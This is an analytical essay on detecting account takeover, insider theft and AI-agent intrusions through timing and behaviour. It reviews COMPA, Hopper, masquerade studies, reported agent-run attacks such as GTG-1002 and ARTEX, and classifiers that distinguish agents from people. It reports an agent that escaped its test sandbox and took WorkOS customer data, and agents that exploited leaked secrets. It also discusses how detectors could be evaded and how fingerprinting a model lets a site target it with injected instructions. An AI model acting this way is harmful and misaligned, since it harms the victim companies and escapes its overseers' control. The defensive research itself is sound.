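COMPA, a detector for stolen social media accounts, looks for sudden changes in what an account posts. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues tested it on 1.4 billion Twitter messages from the summer of 2011 (*COMPA*, 2013). COMPA profiles each user by features such as the usual hour of posting, application, language, topics and linked websites. The application carried by far the most weight (3.3, against 0.88 for the hour of day). The profile does not include the number of messages per minute.

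COMPA raises an alarm only if at least ten similar messages appear within an hour and enough of them are unusual for the accounts that sent them. In a group of ten, at least eight must be unusual. The required share falls as the group grows, to a tenth for groups of 144 or more.

This second condition matters a great deal, because the profiles alone would have overwhelmed a security team with false alarms. When Egele and colleagues checked single messages from 64,368 randomly chosen users, 4 per cent of the messages did not match their sender's profile. The researchers set aside those from popular applications, inspected the remaining 2,191 by hand and found nothing malicious.

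With both conditions in place, and with messages grouped by text, COMPA flagged 343,229 accounts. The researchers could not confirm that 12,382 of them (3.6 per cent) were stolen, so its precision was about 96 per cent. They checked only a sample of accounts from each campaign. The share of stolen accounts that COMPA missed is less certain, because nobody knows how many there were. In a small check, the researchers found 79 messages with links on public blacklists and judged that 41 came from stolen accounts. COMPA would have caught 40 of these if Twitter had not limited profile downloads.

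COMPA can't raise an alarm about a thief who posts through only one account. On 4 July 2011, someone took over the Fox News politics account and announced that President Obama had been assassinated. The false posts differed from the account's history in everything except language, but there were too few similar messages to form a group. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2017) later adapted the method to individual high-profile accounts.

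The second detector, Hopper, looks for intruders who move from one machine to another inside a company. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (*Hopper*, 2021) tested it on 15 months of sign-ins between machines at the file storage company Dropbox. They reasoned that an intruder who starts on an ordinary employee's laptop usually needs someone else's credentials to reach anything valuable. Hopper therefore links sign-ins into paths and looks for any that switch to another person's credentials and then reach a machine the first person hasn't used. If it isn't clear whether a switch took place, Hopper ranks the paths by how rare their steps are and reports only the most suspicious.

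Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks (94.5 per cent) and raised about nine false alarms a day. An earlier method that looked for rare sign-ins raised nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number of attacks. When limited to about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught fewer than half of the attacks.

These are strong results, but 326 of the 327 attacks were simulations. The other was carried out by Dropbox's own red team, employees who attack the company to test its defences. In two of the three kinds of simulated attack, the intruder continued until he reached either a particularly valuable server or a machine that the first victim couldn't use. This is close to the behaviour Hopper was built to find, so its detection rate against real intruders could be lower.

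Hopper treats two sign-ins as possibly connected if the second follows within 24 hours, but it does not measure speed, so an intruder who moves on after ten hours looks the same as one who moves on after ten seconds. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the intruder moves by hand, and excluded malicious software that spreads on its own. Their test therefore shows that a company can catch a patient human intruder from the route he takes.

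Both teams had to filter out legitimate automation to make their detectors usable. Ho and colleagues removed more than 16 million routine sign-ins by service accounts, which came from only about 30 combinations of account and machines. Even then, a script that administrators ran to set up laptops caused about 920 of Hopper's 3,560 false alarms. Egele and colleagues removed six popular applications, including the game Mafia Wars, from their Facebook data because the applications' automatic posts caused so many false alarms. A speed rule would have more trouble with legitimate automation, because it looks for fast, repetitive activity.

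### Masqueraders at the command line

The main experiment on people who use a colleague's account is much older. For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues recorded the first 15,000 Unix commands that each of about 70 people ran. They chose 50 of them as victims and inserted stretches of the other 20 people's commands into the victims' records. They trained each detection method on a victim's first 5,000 commands and tested it on the rest in blocks of 100, without knowing where the inserted commands were.

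The 40 masquerades made up 4.74 per cent of the test data. The table's last column is calculated from that share and the two error rates.

| Method | What it compares with the user's past | False alarms | Missed detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for the user or rare among all users | 1.4% | 60.6% | 58% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% | 34% |
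| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences of commands | 3.2% | 50.7% | 43% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% | 25% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% | 33% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is one of four predicted | 2.7% | 58.9% | 43% |

The most sensitive method missed almost a third of the masqueraders' blocks, and two-thirds of its alarms were false. When the researchers fixed the false alarm rate at 1 per cent, the methods caught between 15 and 30 per cent of masquerades within the first 100 commands. After about 1,000 commands, most methods had caught 40 to 50 per cent, but half of the masquerades lasted 400 commands or fewer and had ended by then.

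Schonlau and colleagues describe their test as a worst case. The masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work, and they did not try to steal anything. A real thief might search for passwords or copy whole directories, which would be easier to notice. But a real thief might also try to imitate the victim, which these masqueraders did not do.

The Unix log recorded when each command started and ended, but the researchers used only the command names and user names, so they didn't test speed. A single speed limit for all users might have been hard to set, because some people took a few days to produce 15,000 commands and others took a few months. If "a few" means the same number in both cases, the fastest users worked about 30 times as fast as the slowest. Some of that difference probably came from scripts, because the log listed every command in a script as if the user had typed it.

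### Simulated insiders and two real ones

Companies rarely publish logs of real insider theft, so many researchers use a synthetic dataset from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University. Software generated the sign-ins, emails, web visits and file copies of an imaginary company. The dataset's creators then added invented cases of misconduct, such as an employee who copies data to a USB drive before leaving for a competitor.

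One popular version of the dataset has 1,000 employees and 70 insiders, while another has 4,000 employees and only five insiders. With only five, each missed insider lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points, and even a perfect result is weak evidence. A detector that catches 55 per cent of insiders on average would catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The dataset is even less suitable for testing speed, because a program generated the time of every event, including those attributed to human employees. A detector that separates insiders from everyone else by the gaps between their actions may only be detecting how the simulator schedules events.

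Two famous leaks involved automated downloading. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 State Department cables with Wget, a free program that downloads files automatically, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Saving that many files by hand would take about 420 hours at six seconds each, the time calculated earlier from the keystroke-level model. The volume should have been a sign that a program was doing the copying, but the army had few tools to detect it. Defense Department officials told a Senate committee in March 2011 that they had limited ability to detect anomalous behaviour on classified networks.

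Edward Snowden, a contractor, worked as a systems administrator at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. The New York Times reported in February 2014, citing interviews with officials, that he had used a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. The officials said the Hawaii site did not yet have the agency's newer monitoring software. Someone questioned his activity at least once, but his explanation sounded legitimate because administrators routinely back up systems and move files in bulk.

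Manning's case supports installing a speed rule, because nobody was watching for bulk downloads and a fairly crude limit might have caught them. Snowden's case shows that an alarm achieves little if the person who receives it can't check the explanation.

### Why insiders are harder to catch than outsiders

An outsider with a stolen password usually has to explore. The hijackers Google studied searched each mailbox to see whether it was worth their time. Storm-2949 listed users, tried applications it could not open, and broke into several secondary systems before it found the right one. Ruth already knows where the invoices are, so if she decides to steal them, she can go straight to the folder, as she does every morning.

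The insider also has permission to be there. A check at sign-in will find nothing wrong, because she uses the right password on her usual laptop at her usual desk. Hopper would not flag her either, because it treats a path as harmless when every sign-in on it uses the person's own credentials. Comparing her with her own past is also less effective, since she created that past and has a good idea of what a normal day looks like.

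Finally, Ruth can spread the theft over as many months as she likes, while a thief with her password has a reason to copy everything quickly because he may lose access as soon as she changes the password. If she adds five invoices a day to her usual 40 files, her z-score is only 1.7. Over 230 working days, she would collect 1,150 invoices without approaching the limit of human speed.

Some insiders are in more of a hurry, for example because they have just resigned or expect to be dismissed. Speed is more likely to expose them, unless their jobs normally involve bulk copying.

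### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests speed on its own. COMPA and Hopper do not use it, the masquerade experiment discarded the timings, and the study of hijackers reports how they behaved but not how many a given rule would catch. Schonlau and colleagues did not test commercial products, partly because those products combine several measurements, which makes each measurement hard to assess separately. They mention Scott's 2000 model of telephone fraud, which uses only the times of events, and suggest combining it with other detectors, but they did not try this.

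The value of a speed rule depends heavily on a number that these studies don't provide, the share of intruders who use scripts. If that share is p, the overall detection rate is

D = p × dₛ + (1 − p) × dₕ

Here dₛ is the detection rate for intruders who use scripts, and dₕ is the rate for those who work by hand. Suppose a rule catches 90 per cent of intruders who use scripts and 1 per cent of those who work by hand. If 80 per cent of intruders use scripts, the rule catches 72 per cent of all intruders. If only 20 per cent use scripts, it catches 19 per cent. The same rule could therefore look effective at one company and ineffective at another.

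To measure properly how much speed helps detection, researchers would need a company's real logs, with accurate timestamps and legitimate scripts left in. They would run the same detector with and without its speed measurements, adjusting both versions to produce the same number of false alarms, so that any difference in detection would be due to speed. They would also have to report the results separately for stolen accounts and insiders, and for scripted and manual work.

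The choice of intrusions could easily bias the result. If the company found its known cases through alarms about bulk downloads, nearly all of them would be fast, and the speed rule would appear to work very well. Google's sample has the opposite bias, because Bursztein and colleagues selected accounts whose owners' recovery claims clearly pointed to manual hijacking. A fair sample would have to include intrusions discovered in ways unrelated to speed, such as through a customer's complaint, a decoy credential or stolen data offered for sale.

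## What has speed revealed in intrusions run by AI agents?

A speed rule should work better against AI agents than against account thieves in general, because agents are always automated and many thieves work by hand. Since November 2025, AI developers, cloud providers and security firms have described intrusions that they attribute wholly or partly to agents, and they have timed many of them. The times are short, but few of the attacks were noticed because of their speed. Investigators mostly worked out the times later and used them to argue that a language model had been involved.

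### What gave the intruders away

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests and sustained a rate of several operations a second. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, but it attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack" rather than the rate, which is closer to the test of endurance than to the test of pace.

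Anthropic also had records of Claude's work against all the targets, which no victim had, so the same attack can look superhuman to the AI provider and ordinary to a victim. Suppose Claude performed three operations a second, spread evenly over 30 organisations. Each organisation would receive one every ten seconds, which is slower than Ruth opening documents by hand. The real activity was probably much less even.

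In an attack on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer on 28 November 2025, the intruder found working keys in publicly readable storage and gained administrator rights eight minutes later. The security firm Sysdig observed the attack, and two of its employees, Brucato and Clark (2026), describe it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. They use the eight minutes as evidence that the intruder had help from a language model. But most of the detection rules they list for the attack look for particular acts, such as creating an access key for another user, or for long runs of commands that list a company's resources.

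In December 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers queried subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers seven minutes after the first activity that Microsoft detected. That speed could not have shown which tool they used, but Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, a security-testing framework that uses AI agents, because the attackers communicated with a web address whose domain hosted a CyberStrikeAI console.

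An agent can also go unnoticed for some time. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an accident involving ARTEX, another such framework, in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. A researcher was testing ARTEX when an agent escaped from its isolated environment, broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS and took customer data. The researcher reports having later deleted the data. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the unauthorised requests. Nobody had intended to attack WorkOS, but the automated intrusion still harmed its security.

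### Bursts of requests

Anthropic argues that the pace of the GTG-1002 campaign "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". It is right that nobody can individually read and approve several operations per second, but a person can approve a whole batch in advance. The group also used ordinary network scanners and password crackers, which send many requests automatically once someone starts them. The rate therefore shows that software was carrying out the operations, and Anthropic knows from Claude's records that the software included Claude.

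In one example from those records, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on it. Anthropic estimates that people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work overall. An agent's attack may therefore pause while a person reviews its work, and an engine that averages the action rate over several hours could miss the bursts between pauses.

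Several outside experts were sceptical of the report. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct the request rate. It first announced thousands of requests per second, then changed this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower but still faster than a person could manage, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it without the logs.

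The highest rate in the ARTEX cases comes from password guessing, a much simpler kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins to Microsoft 365 accounts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, or 48 a second. No person could try passwords that fast, but a short script can. The gang that Google described in 2013 tried more than 100 accounts a second without a language model. The most extreme speed is therefore poor evidence of an agent.

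The variety of the requests is more informative. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft considers bursts of varied, abnormal requests from one source the most reliable sign of the framework. A simple script sends the same request to many targets, while an agent tries one variation after another on the same target. However, commercial scanners also carry many different probes, so to distinguish an agent from a scanner, an analyst would need to see that each request depended on the response to an earlier one.

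### Several identities at once

Brucato and Clark found that the intruder in the AWS case used 19 identities, counting five user accounts and 14 sessions in which it took on one of six roles. A role is a set of permissions that an account can borrow for a limited time. The intruder also used a tool that changed the network address for every request.

An engine that counts events separately for each account or address would undercount this intruder's activity. To combine the counts, it has to record which account assumed each role.

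The security firm Sygnia described the opposite pattern: someone used four keys from four accounts within a second, all from one network address. A person would need longer to paste in one key and run a command, so this was certainly automated. It did not require a language model, since a script can loop through a list of keys. A company's own deployment tool might do the same if it manages all four accounts. The pattern is more suspicious if the keys belong to people or programs with no reason to share an address, but then the evidence of theft comes from who owns the keys, not from the speed.

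### Code written during the attack

To get administrator rights, the AWS intruder replaced the code of a small program that already ran with high permissions in the victim's account. The first user targeted was not an administrator. The intruder changed the code three times and eventually created a new key for a user who was an administrator. Brucato and Clark argue that the speed of writing, together with the code's comments and thorough error handling, "strongly suggests LLM generation".

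The final version of the code has about 1,600 characters, not counting indentation. Just copying it would take a little over six minutes at the average typing speed in the study by Dhakal and colleagues, or 2.7 minutes at 120 words a minute. The intruder had eight minutes for everything, including exploring the account and finding the administrators, so it is very unlikely that someone wrote the code by hand during the attack.

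But Brucato and Clark note that this way of gaining rights is already documented, so a person could have prepared a script in advance and changed only the target's name, which takes seconds. The eight minutes rule out slow manual work, but they don't distinguish a language model from a well-prepared human.

The mistakes in the AWS intrusion are better evidence of AI use than its speed. The intruder tried to take on roles in accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, which did not belong to the victim's organisation. A script left in the victim's storage tried to download code from a nonexistent web page supposedly belonging to Anthropic. Language models often invent plausible details of this kind. Anthropic found the same weakness in the GTG-1002 campaign, where Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The AWS intruder also named one session "claude-session", although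 anyone can choose that name. This evidence doesn't show whether an agent ran the attack or a person pasted in code from a chatbot.

### Failures corrected within seconds

An agent can read an error message and change its next step, which a simple script can't do unless its author anticipated the error. Microsoft has emphasized this ability. Its *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) described attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets that applications use to sign in. Agents then used the secrets to act inside the affected companies. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub to taking data from a key vault in five minutes.

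The details come from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. A batch of requests to the vault failed because it used the wrong version of the interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent sent requests with the right version and succeeded. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) also reports that technical changes and successful attempts followed failed requests, and says Microsoft presents this as an indication of how agents behave. GitGuardian attributes the five-minute theft to a tool called ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

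Kieras's times suggest that 28 seconds is not too fast for a person. Suppose an administrator recalls the last command, types a new ten-character version number and presses Enter. Those 12 keystrokes take 0.28 seconds each, and two routine mental acts add 2.4 seconds, for a total of just under six seconds. That leaves about 22 seconds to read the error and find the right version, which is enough for someone who knows the service well. A script with a list of versions to try would probably need less than a second.

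One correction in 28 seconds is therefore weak evidence of an agent. A series of such corrections would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the errors varied and the corrections continued for hours. A person would tire or need to look something up, and a script would eventually run into an error its author had not foreseen.

Microsoft makes a similar argument about the internet provider. When the attackers' direct connection to the outside failed, they worked out the cause and found another route within minutes. Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that nobody could have "anticipated or scripted in advance" this obstacle, so the speed of the response strongly suggests AI assistance. The argument is reasonable, but blocked connections are common enough that an attacker can prepare several routes, and a skilled person can also diagnose a blocked connection in minutes. Microsoft also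 says that the evidence does not establish complete autonomy.

Automated attackers also repeat failures without learning from them. The AWS intruder tried five times to start the same very large rented computer, which the provider had no capacity to supply, before settling for a smaller one. Microsoft also found duplicated effort at the internet provider. An engine that counts failed requests could detect repeated failures even if the overall request rate was modest, but many legitimate programs retry failed requests, so the count would need its own baseline.

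### Stages that overlap

Investigators usually describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages in which the intruder gets in, looks around, finds more credentials, moves to other machines and copies data. One person tends to work through these stages roughly in order, because each needs attention. At the internet provider, Microsoft found that copying data, spreading to other servers, installing tools and setting up communications sometimes overlapped. Within 13 minutes of the first detected activity, the attackers had placed programs for running commands on three more servers.

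The design of ARTEX shows how such an overlap can happen. According to Cybersecurity360, one agent divides the operator's goal into smaller ones that it can check. A second agent plans short tasks and hands them to several workers, which run commands and record what they find in a shared map. The planner issues more tasks after each new discovery. The workers don't have to wait for one another, so one can copy a database while another tests a password it found there.

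This is the parallel work described earlier, but with different activities instead of many copies of the same one. An engine can look for it by labelling each event with its stage and counting the stages active in each minute. Suppose Ruth's account lists users, reads a database and signs in to three servers within 60 seconds, and keeps doing all three for 15 minutes. Ruth could do something else while a long download ran, but she couldn't keep making decisions in all three activities.

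Ordinary scripts and teams of human intruders can also run tasks in parallel. Overlapping tasks are most convincing as evidence of an agent when one adapts to failures while the others continue. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this combination is among the signs Microsoft tells defenders to watch for. Microsoft saw similar patterns in seven other intrusions, along with matching task names and commands, but has not confirmed that the attackers used CyberStrikeAI in any of them.

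Even then, a person may have been directing the agent. According to Help Net Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. A human operator directed the agents at key decisions. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of the organisations.

### Accounts that never belonged to a person

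In the five-minute case, the agent signed in as a service principal, the identity an application uses in Microsoft's Entra. A superhuman pace is weak evidence of compromise for such an account, because its rightful user is also a program. Help Net Security points out that a valid secret produces a valid sign-in, and the activity that follows looks like an application doing its job. Rules that flag repeated failed sign-ins don't trigger.

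The same difficulty arises with Storm-3168, Microsoft's name for activity it described in September 2026. In *Storm-3168*, Weizman and Mudi (2026) report agent-driven attacks that used compromised service principals to explore Azure, obtain credentials and delete resources. To detect an intruder in such an account, the engine has to compare the application's behavior with its past behavior. For example, if an application has read the same two secrets every night for a year and suddenly lists every vault in the company, that change is suspicious regardless of how fast the application acts.

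### The race between alarm and theft

Even a correct alarm prevents a theft only if someone acts on it in time. Let a be the time the software takes to raise the alarm, r the time until an analyst responds, and c the time the analyst needs to understand the alarm and cut off access. If the thief needs a time T from the first logged action, the company keeps its data only if

a + r + c < T

Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* applies this problem to the five-minute theft. A security team might meet its target of answering every alarm within five minutes, and the company would record a success, even though the data may already be gone by the time an analyst starts to investigate.

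If the software takes one minute, the analyst responds in five and cutting off access takes another ten, the total is 16 minutes. The table compares this total with the published times, on the generous assumption that the first action in each interval triggers the alarm.

| What was timed | Time | Who reported it | Is 16 minutes fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of GitHub to data leaving the key vault | 5 minutes | Microsoft | No |
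| First detected activity to query of subscriber records | 7 minutes | Microsoft | No |
| Theft of AWS keys to administrator rights | 8 minutes | Sysdig | No |
| Compromised account to deep system access | 15 minutes | Google | No, by a minute |
| First targeting to privileged access, Storm-0940 | Under 3 hours | Microsoft | Probably |

The intervals start and end at different points, so the table can't show which attack was fastest. Two end with data and the other three with access. The seven minutes begin with the first activity Microsoft detected, so the attackers may have been inside for longer.

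The victim had less than the full five minutes to respond, because the agent spent part of that time searching GitHub and the victim's logs could not show the attack until the agent signed in. The search may not take long. In a test that Help Net Security describes, GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a simulated code repository with nine planted credentials. The agent started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention them, and found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. The model then declined to use them, so the test did not measure the later steps.

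Real responses can take much longer than 16 minutes. Microsoft warns customers that some cloud services deliver their logs hours late. People also hesitate to interrupt a business. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". A faster analyst would help in the 15-minute case but hardly in the five-minute one, where the realistic defences are automatic blocking or credentials that expire quickly.

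A late response can still help. The AWS intruder became an administrator after eight minutes, then copied data, ran AI models at the victim's expense and rented an expensive computer. The intruder had also prepared a program that would give new credentials to anyone who visited a web page, but Brucato and Clark conclude that it was not in place before the intruder lost access. The response came too late to protect the administrator's account, but it apparently stopped the intruder from setting up a way back in.

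### The cases that nobody noticed

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reports a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of these attacks put services out of action or breached systems. The attackers used common tools and familiar weaknesses, but they had become faster and more persistent, at low cost. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* summarises the post closely.

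The NCSC wrote that agentic attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed", Help Net Security reports. They produce heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, which makes them easier to notice. The NCSC warned that this could change if developers design future frameworks for stealth. Its advice includes thorough logging and limits on how many requests each account, key and session can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

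Published cases probably overrepresent fast attacks, because they include only intrusions that someone noticed, and defenders are more likely to notice a fast, clumsy agent than a slow, careful one. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions, half of them fast and half slow, and defenders notice 80 per cent of the fast ones and 10 per cent of the slow ones. Defenders would find 40 fast intrusions and 5 slow ones, so 89 per cent of the known cases would be fast, even though only half of all the intrusions were.

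Published cases are also biased toward fast attacks, because the companies that report them mostly sell security products or AI models, and fast attacks attract more attention. Infobae notes that the five-minute theft is a single observed case, not an average. If investigators use speed to decide whether an agent ran an intrusion, they will mistake slow agents for people, and agents will seem to carry out only fast attacks.

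Some of the evidence avoids this problem because researchers can check it by examining the software, without waiting for someone to notice an attack. For example, Help Net Security reports that ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity by default. This applies only to the default version, however, and attackers already change details such as their network addresses.

According to Eurasia Review, Amazon used a network of decoy sensors during an investigation to collect the agents' own working records, including records of activity against organizations whose systems Amazon could not see. Such records can include slow and failed attempts, but investigators have to check them against the victims' logs because an agent may record a theft that never happened.

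Laboratory tests have not yet filled this gap in the evidence. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

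## Can timing tell an AI agent from a person?

Timing can often show that a program is operating an account, and in controlled tests it has helped researchers identify which AI agent was used. It can't show whether the account's owner authorized the agent. Agents are also fast only some of the time. One may take longer than a person to decide where to click, then fill in a whole form within milliseconds.

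### How an agent spends its time

An agent works in rounds. Its harness, the program that connects the language model to a browser or command line, captures the current page or the output of the last command and sends it to the model. The model chooses what to do next, the harness does it, and a new round begins. If capturing the page and waiting for the model take w seconds, the model chooses k actions per round, and each action takes a seconds, the agent's average pace in actions per second is

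k / (w + k × a)

Suppose Ruth's agent waits five seconds per round and needs 0.05 seconds per action. If it takes one action per round, it performs 12 a minute, which a person could match. If it plans ten actions per round, it averages 109 a minute and reaches 20 a second during each burst, although the model is no quicker than before. The model can also write a script that reads all 400 invoices as a single action, and the log will look like that of any other script.

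At a command line, agents can be quick at every step. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), test agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. An average typist needs several times as long to enter a 40-character command.

Browsing can be much slower. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit seven simple web pages and do a short task on each. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sent requests in short bursts with long pauses between them, and 7 of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, or 100 seconds a page. The researchers think it was probably waiting for confirmation or reasoning for longer. AutoGen, an open-source framework, left the longest gaps between actions, perhaps because it calls the model before each one. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both acted at even intervals, though Gemini was slow and Claude was fast.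 A test for regular timing would therefore be more likely to detect Gemini than ChatGPT.

Whether an agent is slower than a person depends on the task and on how long the model takes to respond. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) asked agents to search a test shop for keyboards, filter the results by price, put the first three in the cart and open it. By Kieras's estimates, a practised person would need about 22 seconds, with 2.5 seconds for each of seven clicks, including the time to decide, and 4.8 seconds to type the search. An agent that does this in eight rounds would match the person at 2.8 seconds a round. It would finish in 14 seconds at 1.7 seconds a round, and in 40 seconds at five. The real agents typically finished each of the study's tasks within three minutes, though Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight. Wang and colleagues don't give times for people,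 so the comparison relies on Kieras's estimates.

### Is it a person or a program?

Both of these 2026 browsing studies compared agents with people. A third, *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), assumed that the visitor was an agent and tried to identify the language model behind it. In all three, a script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling and keystrokes, and the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the visitor.

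| Study | Agents | People | Websites | What the classifier had to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 browsing agents | 56 students | A test site with flight booking, a shop and a forum | One of the agents, or a person |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 browsing agents | 30 volunteers | A test site with seven pages | One of the agents, a person, or one of three web crawlers |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, mostly in one harness | None | Wikipedia and Amazon | One of the models |

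The studies report most of their results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, P, with recall, R, which is the share of an agent's sessions that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The scores below are averages over everything the classifier had to identify, unless the text names a single agent or model.

Typing exposed several of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested. These are the average times in milliseconds for those that pressed keys one by one:

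| Who typed | From releasing one key to pressing the next | Time each key stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 |

The students' two figures add up to 218 milliseconds from one press to the next, close to the 239 that Dhakal and colleagues found. The students' gaps also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for each of these agents.

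AI agents often enter text without typing, which leaves no keystrokes to time. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet pasted their text. Claude normally changed the contents of a field without pressing any keys, and typed only when the researchers told it to. Skyvern inserted all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and typed the rest. The most useful behavioural feature in the study's full classifier was whether a paste had occurred, but this doesn't measure speed, and people paste too. The curve of the mouse's path ranked second. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the target instead of moving across the screen as people's do. The typical times for holding a key and for moving to the next one ranked third and fourth.

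These behavioural features gave an F1 of 0.999. Features of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, gave 0.82. The behavioural score took about three minutes to level off. Most agents needed roughly that long for a whole task, so a website relying on behaviour alone would get its best answer when the agent had nearly finished. With both kinds of feature, the score levelled off in about a minute.

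Wang and colleagues did not measure the pauses between an agent's steps, and a company's cloud logs don't contain keystrokes. The timing test by Kang and colleagues is closer to what an analyst can do with such logs. It used nine features, including the average gap between requests and the number of requests per second. With these features alone, the classifier put 85.7 per cent of sessions in the right category, but its F1 score for people was only 0.54, the lowest of the ten categories. If precision and recall were equal, it recognised about 16 of the 30 people and labelled about 14 other sessions as human. The F1 scores for crawlers were 0.98 or higher. Request timing therefore identified traditional automation well but did poorly at separating people from AI agents.

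Timing alone also worked poorly early on, scoring about 0.3 after the first few requests, because a few gaps give little information about an agent's usual pace. Combining it with browser behaviour and network connection details raised the score above 0.6 after three requests.

Kang and colleagues used 108 behavioural features from complete sessions and identified every agent and person correctly. Some of these features measure time, such as the gaps between actions and how long a key stays down, so timing may have been necessary for the perfect score. Others capture how an agent reads a page. For example, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel.

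A perfect score on 30 sessions per category is also less conclusive than it looks, because a classifier that misses nearly 10 per cent of a category's sessions would still get all 30 right about one time in twenty. All the volunteers used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the network features may partly reflect that laptop rather than human browsing. This doesn't affect the mouse and keyboard results in the same way.

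### Which agent is it?

A website operator who detects an agent may also want to know which one it is. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious site could identify the model and then show it instructions known to work against that model. A security team could use the same method to check whether the agent in Ruth's account is the one she normally uses.

The researchers gave 14 models two sets of questions to answer on Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, so differences in behaviour should have come mainly from the models. The average F1 score for identifying the model ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across the four sets, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The study's headline figure of 96 per cent is the score for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest score for any model was 45 per cent, on one of the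 Amazon sets.

The classifier used 41 features, 15 of which measured time. In the researchers' analysis of the Wikipedia questions, the most important features were the variation in the gaps between events, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. A smaller test with three models separated timing from the content of the actions, such as where the agent clicked and how far it scrolled. Timing alone scored 0.80 to 0.85, content alone 0.70 to 0.73, and both together 0.83 to 0.84, where guessing would score 0.33. In this test, content added little to timing.

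How long a model takes to respond also depends on the computer that runs it. In the main experiment, nine models ran on the researchers' own machines and five on commercial services, which could have made some of them easier to tell apart. In the three-model test, Lugoloobi and colleagues partly checked for this by training the classifier on data from one program for running the models and testing it on data from another. The scores stayed high, but they did not vary the processors or the location of the servers. If a provider moves a model to faster hardware, its timing may change suddenly even though the model is the same.

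Identification also required many recorded events. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An agent that needs only a handful of clicks to change Ruth's bank details would finish long before the hundredth event.

### New tasks and new agents

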